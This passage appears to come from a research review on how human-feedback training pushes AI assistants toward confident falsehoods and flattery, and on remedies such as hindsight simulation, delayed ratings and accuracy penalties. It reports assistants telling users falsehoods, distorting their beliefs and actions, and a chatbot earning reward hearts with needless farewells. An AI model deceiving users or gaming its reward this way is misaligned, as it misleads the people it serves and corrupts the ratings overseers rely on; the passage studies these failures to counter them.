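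Simply making raters think about truth has had mixed results. In one experiment, Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues offered people a choice between an ordinary answer and one that marked every true and false statement. At first, 60 per cent preferred the ordinary answer. Another group had to decide whether a sentence was true after each choice, and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong. That group chose the ordinary answer only 51 per cent of the time.

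The same requirement barely changed the preference for confident falsehoods over admissions of ignorance, which was 68 per cent with it and 70 per cent without it. In the experiment with marked answers, the marks helped participants pass the test and avoid the wait, so some may have chosen the marked version for convenience. In the experiment with admissions of ignorance, participants could usually pass whichever answer they chose, and 85 per cent of those who chose the falsehood passed. A check on accuracy may therefore change ratings only if a false answer leaves the rater worse off.

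### Delayed and better-informed ratings

A false answer can seem helpful until someone acts on it. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells Ana that a cheap camera works underwater. She gives the answer a thumbs-up, but she would rate it much lower after water ruined the camera.

*RLHS* (2025) tested a way to give raters some of this hindsight without making them wait. Raters judged each answer after seeing a simulation of what would happen if the user followed the assistant's advice. In three kinds of consultation, and in experiments with people, assistants trained on these ratings were significantly more useful than those trained on immediate feedback, and users remained satisfied. The method depends on a realistic simulation, because the false answer will still get a good rating if the simulation wrongly shows the camera surviving the water.

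Real delayed ratings avoid this problem, and after the GPT-4o update OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. But waiting helps only if people discover the mistake. In *Who's in Charge?*, users who had sent messages drafted by the assistant often regretted it, and conversations in which the assistant had distorted users' actions got lower ratings than usual. Most users who had adopted false beliefs, however, continued to believe them. A user convinced of a conspiracy might rate the conversation just as favourably a month later as immediately afterwards.

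### Rewarding accuracy as well as approval

A reward based on checked facts does not depend on the user noticing an error, but it would have to outweigh raters' preference for confident falsehoods. In the experiment on such falsehoods, people chose the false answer 247 times and the admission of ignorance 108 times. A reward model trained on those choices would give the falsehood an advantage of roughly 0.83, the logarithm of that ratio. If the assistant initially gave both answers equally often, training at β = 0.25 would make 96 per cent of its answers false.

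| Penalty for a false answer | False answers after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 79% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 1% |

The penalty has to exceed 0.83 before training favours the honest answer at all. A bonus for correct answers would not work here, because an admission of ignorance contains no correct answer to reward. The calculation also assumes that a checker catches every falsehood. This is realistic for sums and capital cities, but much less so for recent events or claims about what someone's partner is thinking, which were a common subject of the distorted beliefs in *Who's in Charge?*

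Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. They tested neither idea. Han and colleagues propose counting the love reward only when an answer also scores highly for helpfulness, which might stop a chatbot from earning hearts with needless farewells. But if the helpfulness score comes from raters who did not check the facts, a pleasant false answer could still earn the reward.

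To correct the preference for typical text, Zhang and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and ask the assistant for several answers, with a probability for each. In their tests, this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse without reducing factual accuracy. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes another approach, which rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. That approach suits jokes and stories, but for factual questions it could reward surprising falsehoods, as Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that news sharing does.
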